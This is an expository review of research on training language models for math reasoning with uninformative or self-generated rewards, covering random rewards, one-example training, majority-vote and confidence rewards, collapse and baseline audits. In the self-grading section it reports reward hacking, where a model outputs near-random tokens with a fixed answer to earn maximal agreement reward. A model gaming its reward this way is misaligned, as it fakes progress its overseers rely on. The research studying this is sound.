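Shao and colleagues then divided the 500 test problems by whether the model answered them in words or code before and after training. After 150 training steps with incorrect labels, the model had switched from words to code on 129 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 22.5% to 77.5%. Those problems accounted for 71 of its 121 additional correct answers. With random rewards, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on the problems where the model switched to code, but fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, on those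 where it used code both times. This is roughly what we would expect if random rewards did little except change how often the model wrote code.

However, writing code more often doesn't explain the whole gain if the model's accuracy with code stayed at its original 60.9%. Writing code every time at that accuracy would have raised its score by only 11.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. The problems it had been answering in words may have been especially suited to code, or training may have improved other habits as well.

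When the model was trained with the answer key instead, its use of code rose at first and then fell. By step 150 it used code on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 before training. On the 103 problems where it reasoned in words both before and after training, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. Shao and colleagues take the decline in code as a sign that the model was learning something real from the accurate reward.

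The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it wrote code. It did so in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. When training improved this model, 93.9% of the gain came from problems on which it stopped writing code. Training therefore moved the two Qwen models in opposite directions, each towards the method that already worked better for it. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code before training, so there was no coding habit to strengthen or weaken.

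### Does the code cause the gain?

Code use and accuracy rose together, so Shao and colleagues tested whether one caused the other. In their simplest test, which involved no training, they made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Most models that didn't already use code effectively got worse. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

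Next they rewarded any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its responses, and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt. Other models gained little.

The reverse experiment rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. If code causes the gains, this should remove them. With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did stop improving. But with incorrect labels, the ban made no difference on MATH-500, and the gains on harder tests shrank without disappearing. Training with ground-truth labels also still worked. Code therefore seems to be the main source of the format reward's gains, but only one of several sources for the other rewards.

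OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B that had gone through supervised training, wrote code 98% of the time and was about half as accurate when it did as when it didn't. The format and incorrect-label rewards had made it worse on their own, but with the ban they raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points. This is some of the better evidence for elicitation because it comes from outside the Qwen family, though the rewards only helped this model once a designer knew which habit to suppress.

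This kind of training can also change habits other than code. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, so Shao and colleagues tried a reward that gave 1 to any response in which no string appeared more than ten times. The reward raised these models' MATH-500 scores but did little for the other models.

A prompt of meaningless "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, a larger gain than the Python prompt gave. This is good evidence that the model could already do much better than its starting score, since filler text can't teach mathematics. But it weakens the case for code in particular, because a prompt can evidently help this model without mentioning Python. It also makes 49.4% look like a doubtful starting point, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the paper's baseline on similar grounds.

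### Training on a single problem

Another line of evidence comes from training with accurate rewards but almost no data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem in each run. To choose candidates, they first trained the model on 1,209 DeepScaleR problems and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each one varied during training. They then filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so the model attempted that problem 1,024 times per step.

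Training on the best single example, a geometry problem, raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with all 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set. Other problems also produced large gains. Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues list, 12 raised MATH-500 by between 28 and 38 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one that was too hard for the model, still added 18 and 9 points. The benefit also extended beyond the topic of the problem. The geometry example improved algebra and number theory, and it improved results on ARC-Easy, a set of non-mathematical questions, while training on the full set made them worse.

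One of the most effective examples asks for a wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail varies with its area and the cube of the speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7 (the answer key's 12.8 is slightly wrong). The untrained model already gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. It is hard to see how such a problem could teach a model geometry or probability, so most of the improvement must have come from somewhere else.

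The timing also suggests that rewards mainly bring out existing abilities. The model mastered its one training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry example, the six-benchmark average rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 1,860, the model trained on the wind problem was answering it with a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems were still readable and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

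Some of the credit belongs to an extra term in the training objective, an entropy bonus that favours varied output. Wang and colleagues found that without it, scores improved little after about step 150. With the bonus alone and no reward, the model still reached 63.4% on MATH-500, a gain of 27.4 points. They then changed the label on the wind problem while keeping the bonus:

| Label for the wind problem | MATH-500 |
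|---|---|
| 12.8 (answer key) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more precise) | 73.4% |
| 929725 (absurd) | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |

The absurd label does about as well as no reward, presumably because no rollout matches it, so no group provides a training signal. The label 4 does worse because the model can earn the reward by making a particular mistake. So about ten points of the gain depend on the label being right, or nearly right, and a wrong label that the model can match does harm. Shao and colleagues' wrong labels may have done less harm because they covered many problems, so training did not keep reinforcing one mistake.

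Like spurious rewards, one-example training helps some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2% with the wind problem, and to 42.8% with the full set. One-example training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 17.5% to 19.0%, although the full set did little better, at 19.8%. Shao and colleagues repeated the method without the entropy bonus and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues also concede that fixing the format of the model's answers may account for most of the gain from some examples and much of the gain from the full set, but they found that the wind problem adds a clear improvement beyond that.

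### From a useless reward to an existing ability

The elicitation argument is that the model already had the ability, since an uninformative reward raised its score. This holds only if the reward is really uninformative, and most of the rewards in these experiments aren't. Majority votes are often right, the wind problem's label is nearly right, and even the incorrect labels favour responses that reach a plausible conclusion. The argument therefore rests mainly on the coin-toss rewards, which raised scores reliably only in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

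Random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, and GRPO trains the model only on its own rollouts, never on worked solutions, so the improvement had to come from the model and the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. But hundreds of small updates might still build up a new method that the base model would almost never have used. Ruling that out requires evidence about the model before training, and there is plenty for Qwen2.5-Math. It already wrote code in 65% of its answers, and changing the prompt alone could raise its score by 15 to 19 points.

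It's less clear that the existing ability is reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar benchmark problems when researchers changed the numbers, but it stopped using code when they retold the same problem with a different story. Shao and colleagues infer that the model had seen many similar problems with code solutions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers, but Chen and colleagues argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. If the memorisation account is right, the existing ability that training brought out was partly recall of memorised answers.

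The argument's weakest step is generalizing from random rewards to all rewards. If patients on a placebo recover almost as well as patients on a drug, it doesn't follow that the drug works by the placebo effect. The drug's own effect is estimated from the difference between the groups. Ground-truth rewards led to higher scores than random rewards, by 7.7 points on MATH-500 and 5.1 on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and by at least 15 points on MATH-500 for OLMo2-7B. Reading these gaps as the effect of accuracy assumes that it adds to the effect of random rewards, which nobody has shown. The decline in code under ground-truth training also suggests that accurate rewards do something different. They might still only be better at eliciting old abilities, and experiments with random rewards can't settle whether they create new ones.

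Shao and colleagues have shifted their emphasis. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they concluded that training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining". They instead warned in the February 2026 revision that random rewards can produce large gains that do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they recommend testing any new training method on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

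The co-authors have never claimed that the result holds at every scale. One of them, Lambert, wrote in his Interconnects post that elicitation could explain most of what reinforcement learning had done for language models before o3. He doubted that it would explain o3, which searched the web in ways he had never seen from a language model. He expected larger training runs to teach models new behaviours.

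## The case for letting the model grade itself, and its limits

Rewards assigned by coin toss raised scores reliably in only one family of models, so they are more useful as an experiment than as a training method. Computing the reward from the model's own outputs is more practical. It also needs no answer key, but the reward still correlates somewhat with correctness, because a model tends to be right more often when its attempts agree or when it is confident.

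Letting a model grade itself is useful because human labels are limited. Answers to school competition problems are easy to get, but harder problems need rarer experts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training a model past human ability means using questions that people may not be able to answer. The model can still grade its attempts at these questions without an answer key, by voting on them.

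### Counting votes

A vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong attempts are spread across different answers. If three attempts reach the right answer and ten reach ten different wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a],\qquad r(x,y_i)=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

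Here a<sub>i</sub> is the final answer in rollout y<sub>i</sub>, and **1** equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first formula selects â, the most common answer among the N rollouts, and the second gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that agrees with it. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem for the vote and ran GRPO on 32 of them. They trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers and one benchmark at a time, so they call the method test-time reinforcement learning.

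They report these changes in single-sample accuracy, where GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

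Training on votes tripled a score on AIME without any labels and, unlike most spurious rewards, also helped Llama. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved nearly as fast with votes as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test answers.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% at the middle level. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them fell from 2,339 tokens (the limit was 3,072) to 624. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably continuing past the answer or failing to present it, and training on votes can correct that quickly. At the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points. Zuo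 and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model lacks the prior knowledge the problems require.

Zuo and colleagues also had to explain why voting works on AIME, where the votes are usually wrong. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer, which serves as the label, was correct on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. When the label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets zero, which they call a "lucky hit". The only rollouts that get the wrong reward are those that match the false label and those that are correct. If 17% of rollouts match the false label and 5% are correct, 78% of the rewards are right.

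An update can make a wrong answer more likely even when most of the rewards are accurate. In that example, the rollouts with the false answer each get an advantage of +2.21, and all the others, including the correct ones, get −0.45. So the high reward accuracy shows that voting does limited harm on hard problems, but the useful signal has to come from the problems where the vote is right.

### Rewarding confidence

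Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Rewarding the model's confidence avoids that, because the probabilities of the tokens are available for any text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* introduces a method called Intuitor, which keeps GRPO as it is and replaces the verifier's score with "self-certainty". The formula in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) measures how far the model's prediction for each token lies from a uniform one:

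$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each token 25% scores 0. If it gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, it scores 0.43. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, it scores 2.08. The reward is the average of these scores over the whole response.

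Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy directly. They tried two versions:

$$r_{\text{token}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathcal H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad r_{\text{sequence}}(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The token version of the entropy reward favours responses in which the model was sure of every next token, while the sequence version favours responses that were likely as a whole, even if the model was uncertain along the way. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 35,000 problems and a related coding model on 25,000. They report that entropy rewards did about as well as GRPO with labels on most tasks, and better on LeetCode programming problems and two of the mathematics benchmarks.

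They also lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it was answering. The model then matched or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a benchmark of scientific programming. Since none of the model's parameters changed, this is strong evidence that making a model more confident can bring out an ability it already has.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from a similar reward on five benchmarks and several model families. It also reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models started at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions, which makes their improvement look larger than it is. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* applies the same idea with only one unlabelled problem and about ten update steps. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text without known test problems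 also improved, so contamination can't fully explain such gains.

Agarwal and colleagues say success requires a model that is already fairly capable and tends to be more confident when it is right. Their gains in mathematics were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, and they got none on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. However, Wang and colleagues improved a Qwen2.5-Math model with an entropy bonus, which favours *higher* entropy, even with no other reward. If raising and lowering entropy both help closely related models, at least part of the early gain must come from something other than confidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on higher entropy alone eventually collapses, whereas their own runs, which lowered entropy, converged.

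### Why self-grading sharpens the prior

The most thorough test of these methods comes from a group that includes several of TTRL's creators. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that self-generated rewards all do the same thing in the end, which is to concentrate the model's probability on whatever it already preferred. For majority voting, the argument runs as follows:

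1. In round k, the training software looks for a policy with a high average reward that stays close to the current one, π<sub>k</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

2. This problem has a known exact solution. It multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows with its reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the total is still 1:

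$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

3. The reward is 1 for responses with the winning answer and 0 for the rest. So before the division by Z, winning responses become e<sup>1/β</sup> times as likely and the others stay as they were. If p<sub>k</sub> is the total probability of the winning answer, its new probability is

$$p^*=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p_k)}$$

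4. In terms of odds, p/(1−p), the update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>.
5. A more likely answer is more likely to win the next vote, so the same answer gets the same boost again. After k full rounds its odds are e<sup>k/β</sup> times what they were at the start, and its probability approaches 1.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. A real update moves only part of the way to the exact solution, but the conclusion holds as long as each update makes some progress and the same answer keeps winning the vote. He et al. checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the small model in most of their experiments, separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers started with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

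The derivation assumes a penalty for moving away from the current model, which He and colleagues left out of most of their runs. An update without the penalty also favours the winning answer, so the omission matters little for the direction of the effect. They prove the result for voting but only sketch it for rewards based on probability or entropy. They say self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a more probable response doesn't always score higher on it.

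Rewarding confidence has the same effect as rewarding votes. For example, if the reward is the log-probability of a response, step 2 raises each probability to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after normalization. The most likely answer gains probability, and the second becomes more likely relative to the third.

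### The same training, right and wrong

Suppose a model answers a problem with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and each round of voting doubles the odds of the winner:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

If A is correct, five rounds raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 97%. If B is correct, they lower it from 30% to 1.8%. The average reward climbs from 0.5 to 0.97 in both cases, so both runs would look successful to someone who saw only the reward. When B is correct, the chance that 16 sampled answers include it also falls, from 99.7% to 25%. Training with an answer key would instead have doubled B's odds each round, raising accuracy to 93%.

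The vote is also noisy when there are few rollouts. If we sample eight answers from this model, B gets more votes than either rival about 16% of the time. Several such wins early in training could in principle make B the most likely answer, but on average the votes push the model towards A.

He et al. looked for this pattern by training a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

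### Where real training departs from the theory

Taken literally, the derivation implies that accuracy will rise and then plateau. If the answer that wins the first vote on each problem keeps winning, accuracy should settle at the share of problems where that answer was right. For most models that would be an improvement, because a vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt.

A model trained with TTRL can score higher in a single attempt than the untrained model does by voting. He et al. report that voting over 1,024 attempts gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 50.8% before training, while a single attempt after training scored 68.1%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures are 37.3% and 48.9%. (He et al. label the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match Zuo et al.'s results on AMC, an easier competition.) Gains this large are hard to explain unless many of the winning answers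 changed from wrong to right during training.

The derivation doesn't account for this because it treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. He and colleagues trained copies of the model on six problems where its most confident response was mostly wrong. The copies kept getting those problems wrong but began to solve two others that the model had previously gotten wrong. They must have learned something that helped on other problems, perhaps a more orderly way of working.

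Shared parameters can also do damage. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on three sets of problems and tested it on other competitions. They describe TTRL as equivalent to their method used at test time. Scores roughly doubled at their peak. On two of the sets, the model matched one trained with labels. On the third, DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder problems, it kept pace only at first. Its score peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the final score from label training, then fell sharply while the run with labels kept improving.

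As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped. When Shafayat and colleagues read the responses, they found strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. Such responses earn the maximum reward, because if a model always answers "1", its answers always agree. This reward hacking goes beyond the sharpening in the A, B and C example, where the model would still settle on a separate answer for each problem.

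### How self-grading fails

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same roughly 17,000 DAPO problems and saw the same rise and fall in accuracy. Early on, training with voting matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy declined. Policy entropy also fell faster with voting than with the answer key, though GRPO's clipping rule also affects entropy.

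They then tried to prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the number of rollouts. Adding the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. With very small update batches, the model collapsed within 20 steps. More rollouts made collapse come sooner, which is surprising because a larger vote is more reliable. With 32 rollouts the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with 8 it lasted for one full pass through the training problems. The likely reason is that a more reliable vote is also more consistent, so it pushes the model harder in the same direction. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

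The form of the collapse depends on the reward:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declines gradually.
- Rewarding the raw probability of a response makes responses shrink. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so a response of ten tokens at 90% each scores 0.35, while one of a hundred such tokens scores 0.00003.
- Rewarding low average entropy makes the model repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so each repetition brings the average down.

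A designer can fix some of these faults. Dividing by length, for example, would remove most of the advantage of short responses, but the model can still exploit the rest of the reward.

He and colleagues conclude that only the timing of collapse varies, and that the timing depends more on the model's prior than on engineering choices. But in their own results, self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, including every number of rollouts they tried, though it improved the model very little. All of these runs used small models, and among those the larger ones collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B failed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama derivative failed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Zuo and colleagues, however, found that larger models gained more from voting. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may produce better votes and also adapt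 faster to whatever the votes reward, but together they make it hard to predict what would happen at the scale of a commercial laboratory.

One practical remedy is to stop training early enough. Shafayat and colleagues recommend watching accuracy on a small set of labelled problems, and Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop. This avoids most of the labelling, but someone still has to produce a few correct answers, which was the original difficulty with questions beyond human ability.

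### Why small datasets are safer

TTRL seems to work partly because it trains on only a few dozen or a few hundred problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 update steps each time. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

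With 32 problems, the model sees each problem 600 times and soon agrees with itself on all of them. After that, all the answers in a group get the same reward, so the rewards no longer change the model. He et al. suggest that the model has learned 32 separate facts without changing its general behaviour, whereas agreement on thousands of problems requires a broader change. Their measurements fit this, though the difference is modest. After 600 steps, the divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

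They also trained directly on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition. The model improved on those problems and on AIME 2024 without collapsing, while training on the full DAPO set led to the usual collapse.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was wrong, often by a wide margin. For most of the run, none of the votes was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. They reasonably take this as further evidence that small datasets are safe. But it also weakens the case for self-grading, because a vote that is always wrong can't show the model which answers are right. Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels, which also came from the model's most common wrong answers, raised scores in much the same way. Some of TTRL's success may therefore come from training on almost any consistent answer.

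### Using collapse as a test

If a better prior delays collapse, the length of the delay could be used to measure the prior. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then almost every rollout agrees with the majority, earns a reward and is wrong. They want to use this step to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with an answer key, so that developers can choose a base model without fully training every candidate.

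The experiments covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more from one pass through DAPO with the answer key. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the usual shortcut, the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. The collapse step also avoids a problem with multiple-choice questions, where 256 guesses are bound to include the right option and so inflate pass@256.

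The test takes fairly little compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with the answer key.

Seven models is a small sample, and they fall into two groups, three that collapsed almost at once and four that lasted more than a hundred steps. A measure that only separated weak models from strong ones would look good on this sample, but developers usually want to choose among strong ones. The indicator also needs correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't, because their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one an answer key would give. Only the training can do without them. A developer without a key would have to watch for some other sign, such as nearly all the rollouts agreeing. Rahman and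 colleagues' experiments with proxy rewards also bear on which models can learn this way.

### Repairing the vote

Several papers from 2026 try to make voting more reliable. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole spread of answers instead of only the most common one, and penalizes overconfident rollouts and problems with little agreement. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the whole distribution, because voting discards all information about the other answers, one of which may be correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the most common answer as a label only when agreement meets a strict standard, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from unpromising answers.

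These ideas only partly help the model that answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when B is correct. If each rollout's reward is the share of rollouts that agree with it, a simple way of using the whole distribution, one round with β set to 1 takes A from 50% to 56% and B from 30% to 27%. The model still moves toward the wrong answer, but more slowly. A strict standard does better here. If an answer needs 60% of the votes, A falls short, and the problem does no harm as long as B doesn't receive a negative label. But the model doesn't learn to answer B either, and a wrong answer with 70% of the votes would still pass.

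Any rule based only on how often each answer appears must assign the same rewards whether A or B is correct. Making the rule more cautious can delay a collapse, perhaps long enough to be useful, but it can't remove this limit. It is also hard to tell when caution is needed. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

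A repair is more likely to work if it brings in more evidence. Co-Reward (He and colleagues) also takes votes on a rephrased version of the question. That can expose an answer that depended on the wording, though a misconception that survives rephrasing will win both votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and checks the candidate answers with outside tools, so the model is no longer quite grading itself. A popular but false answer can then lose to a less popular one. For example, a program that repeats a calculation can distinguish the right answer from a wrong one that the model gives more often. This could remove the limit wherever the tool catches the mistake, but the tool would miss it if the model had set up the wrong calculation.

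### When checking is easier than solving

For some problems, checking an answer takes much less skill than finding one. Making 20 from 4, 7 and 8, using each number once, means trying different combinations, but anyone can see that 4 × 7 − 8 works. An integral can be difficult to find in closed form, but a computer can test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points. He and colleagues see more promise in rewards of this kind, because a checker that does the arithmetic doesn't get worse as the model changes. They also discuss rewards from ordinary text, where a model reasons about what comes next in a document and is rewarded for predicting it correctly. The document supplies the answer, so no one has to label the text.

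One experiment tested self-grading by training two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 number puzzles called Countdown. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether the expression was valid and reached the target. That judgment was the reward. Both models ended up more accurate on new puzzles than when trained with an entropy reward.

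About 200 steps into training, the model's verdicts became less accurate, apparently because it had begun producing expressions that its own checks wrongly accepted. The verdicts then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. This is encouraging because accuracy fell and did not recover with voting and entropy rewards.

The result is preliminary, as He and colleagues say. It comes from one kind of puzzle and two small models, and reward accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%. It also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. The instruction-trained version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

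He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, but in this experiment the model did the checking itself. The signal was independent of the model's preferences only to the extent that its arithmetic was reliable. A short program could have checked every expression perfectly, so Countdown is a convenient test, but self-verification is unnecessary for it. The method would be most valuable for questions that no such program can check, where the reward would depend more on the model's own judgement.

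## Are the gains from uninformative rewards real?

A gain from training is the difference between a model's test scores before and after training. It can mislead if the researchers underestimated the untrained model, if the model had already seen the test problems, or if training taught it to recall answers instead of working them out. Critics have raised all three objections to the random-reward results, and evidence supports each one.

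### How good was the model to begin with?

In May 2025, the same month as Shao and colleagues' first results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an audit of the scores that papers report for untrained models. It covered seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the work on training with one example, and three papers on rewarding a model's confidence. They compared each reported score with the Qwen developers' official figure or with one from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a standardized re-evaluation that Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers had significantly underreported the untrained model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly.

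Nothing exotic is needed to get the higher starting scores. Chandak and colleagues list ordinary settings, such as the sampling temperature, the limit on response length, the way the software finds the answer, and whether the prompt includes a few worked examples. These settings make a big difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model with the largest random-reward gains. *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, two other papers on reinforcement learning, give starting scores close to the standardized one:

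| Who tested the untrained model | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 46.7% |
| Shao and colleagues, default prompt | 49.4% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.6% |
| *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | 64.3% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 64.8% |
| Shao and colleagues, filler-text prompt | 68.8% |

The irrelevant "Lorem ipsum" prompt scores highest, 19.4 points above the default. In a follow-up post to Spurious Rewards, Shao and colleagues report that it beat every established prompt they tried, including the one from the standardized re-evaluation.

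The measured gains depend heavily on the starting score. Random rewards took the model to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above a starting score of 49.4%, but only 6.5 above the standardized starting score of 64.3% and 2.0 above the filler-text score of 68.8%. Ground-truth rewards took it to 78.5%, a gain of 29.1, 14.2 or 9.7 points over the same three baselines. Random rewards therefore achieve almost three-quarters of the ground-truth gain when measured from the first baseline, but only about 46% from the second and 21% from the third. The format reward's final score of 63.2% is slightly below the standardized starting score.

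The one-example result has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%, but a one-sentence prompt telling the untrained model to use Python raises it to 60.4%, about two-thirds of the same gain.

Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarizes the audit's other complaints second-hand. The untrained models in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* lost points on GSM8K for not following the required format, and they scored higher than the trained models with the usual answer box. The trained Intuitor model did not beat its base model's official score with worked examples in the prompt. The VeriFree comparison used a temperature of zero, which lowers performance according to the Qwen3 documentation.

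### What the low baseline explains

The audit is limited because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models. A better test might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain as large as before. The 6.5-point difference between 70.8 and 64.3 is only a rough guide because the two scores come from different test procedures. When a reader of the audit suggested that the papers provide too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions, Chandak and colleagues agreed.

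Spurious Rewards reports that its results hold across several prompts. This is relevant, but it doesn't answer the auditors' main point. If changing the prompt gives most of the same improvement, the improvement is weak evidence that training made the model better at reasoning.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the low scores to the chat template, a set of markers that divides text into the turns of a conversation. Base models learn from ordinary text without these markers, and Wu and colleagues found that adding them made both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less accurate. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template and recovering the score it had without one. Training the instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the template, produced only marginal gains.

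Still, when the same researchers repeated Shao and colleagues' experiment, random and incorrect rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 and had little effect on Llama or harmed it. Training on random rewards can therefore change Qwen2.5-Math-7B in a way that raises its score under a fixed prompt, but the 21.4-point gain can't be taken as a measure of how much better the model became at mathematics.

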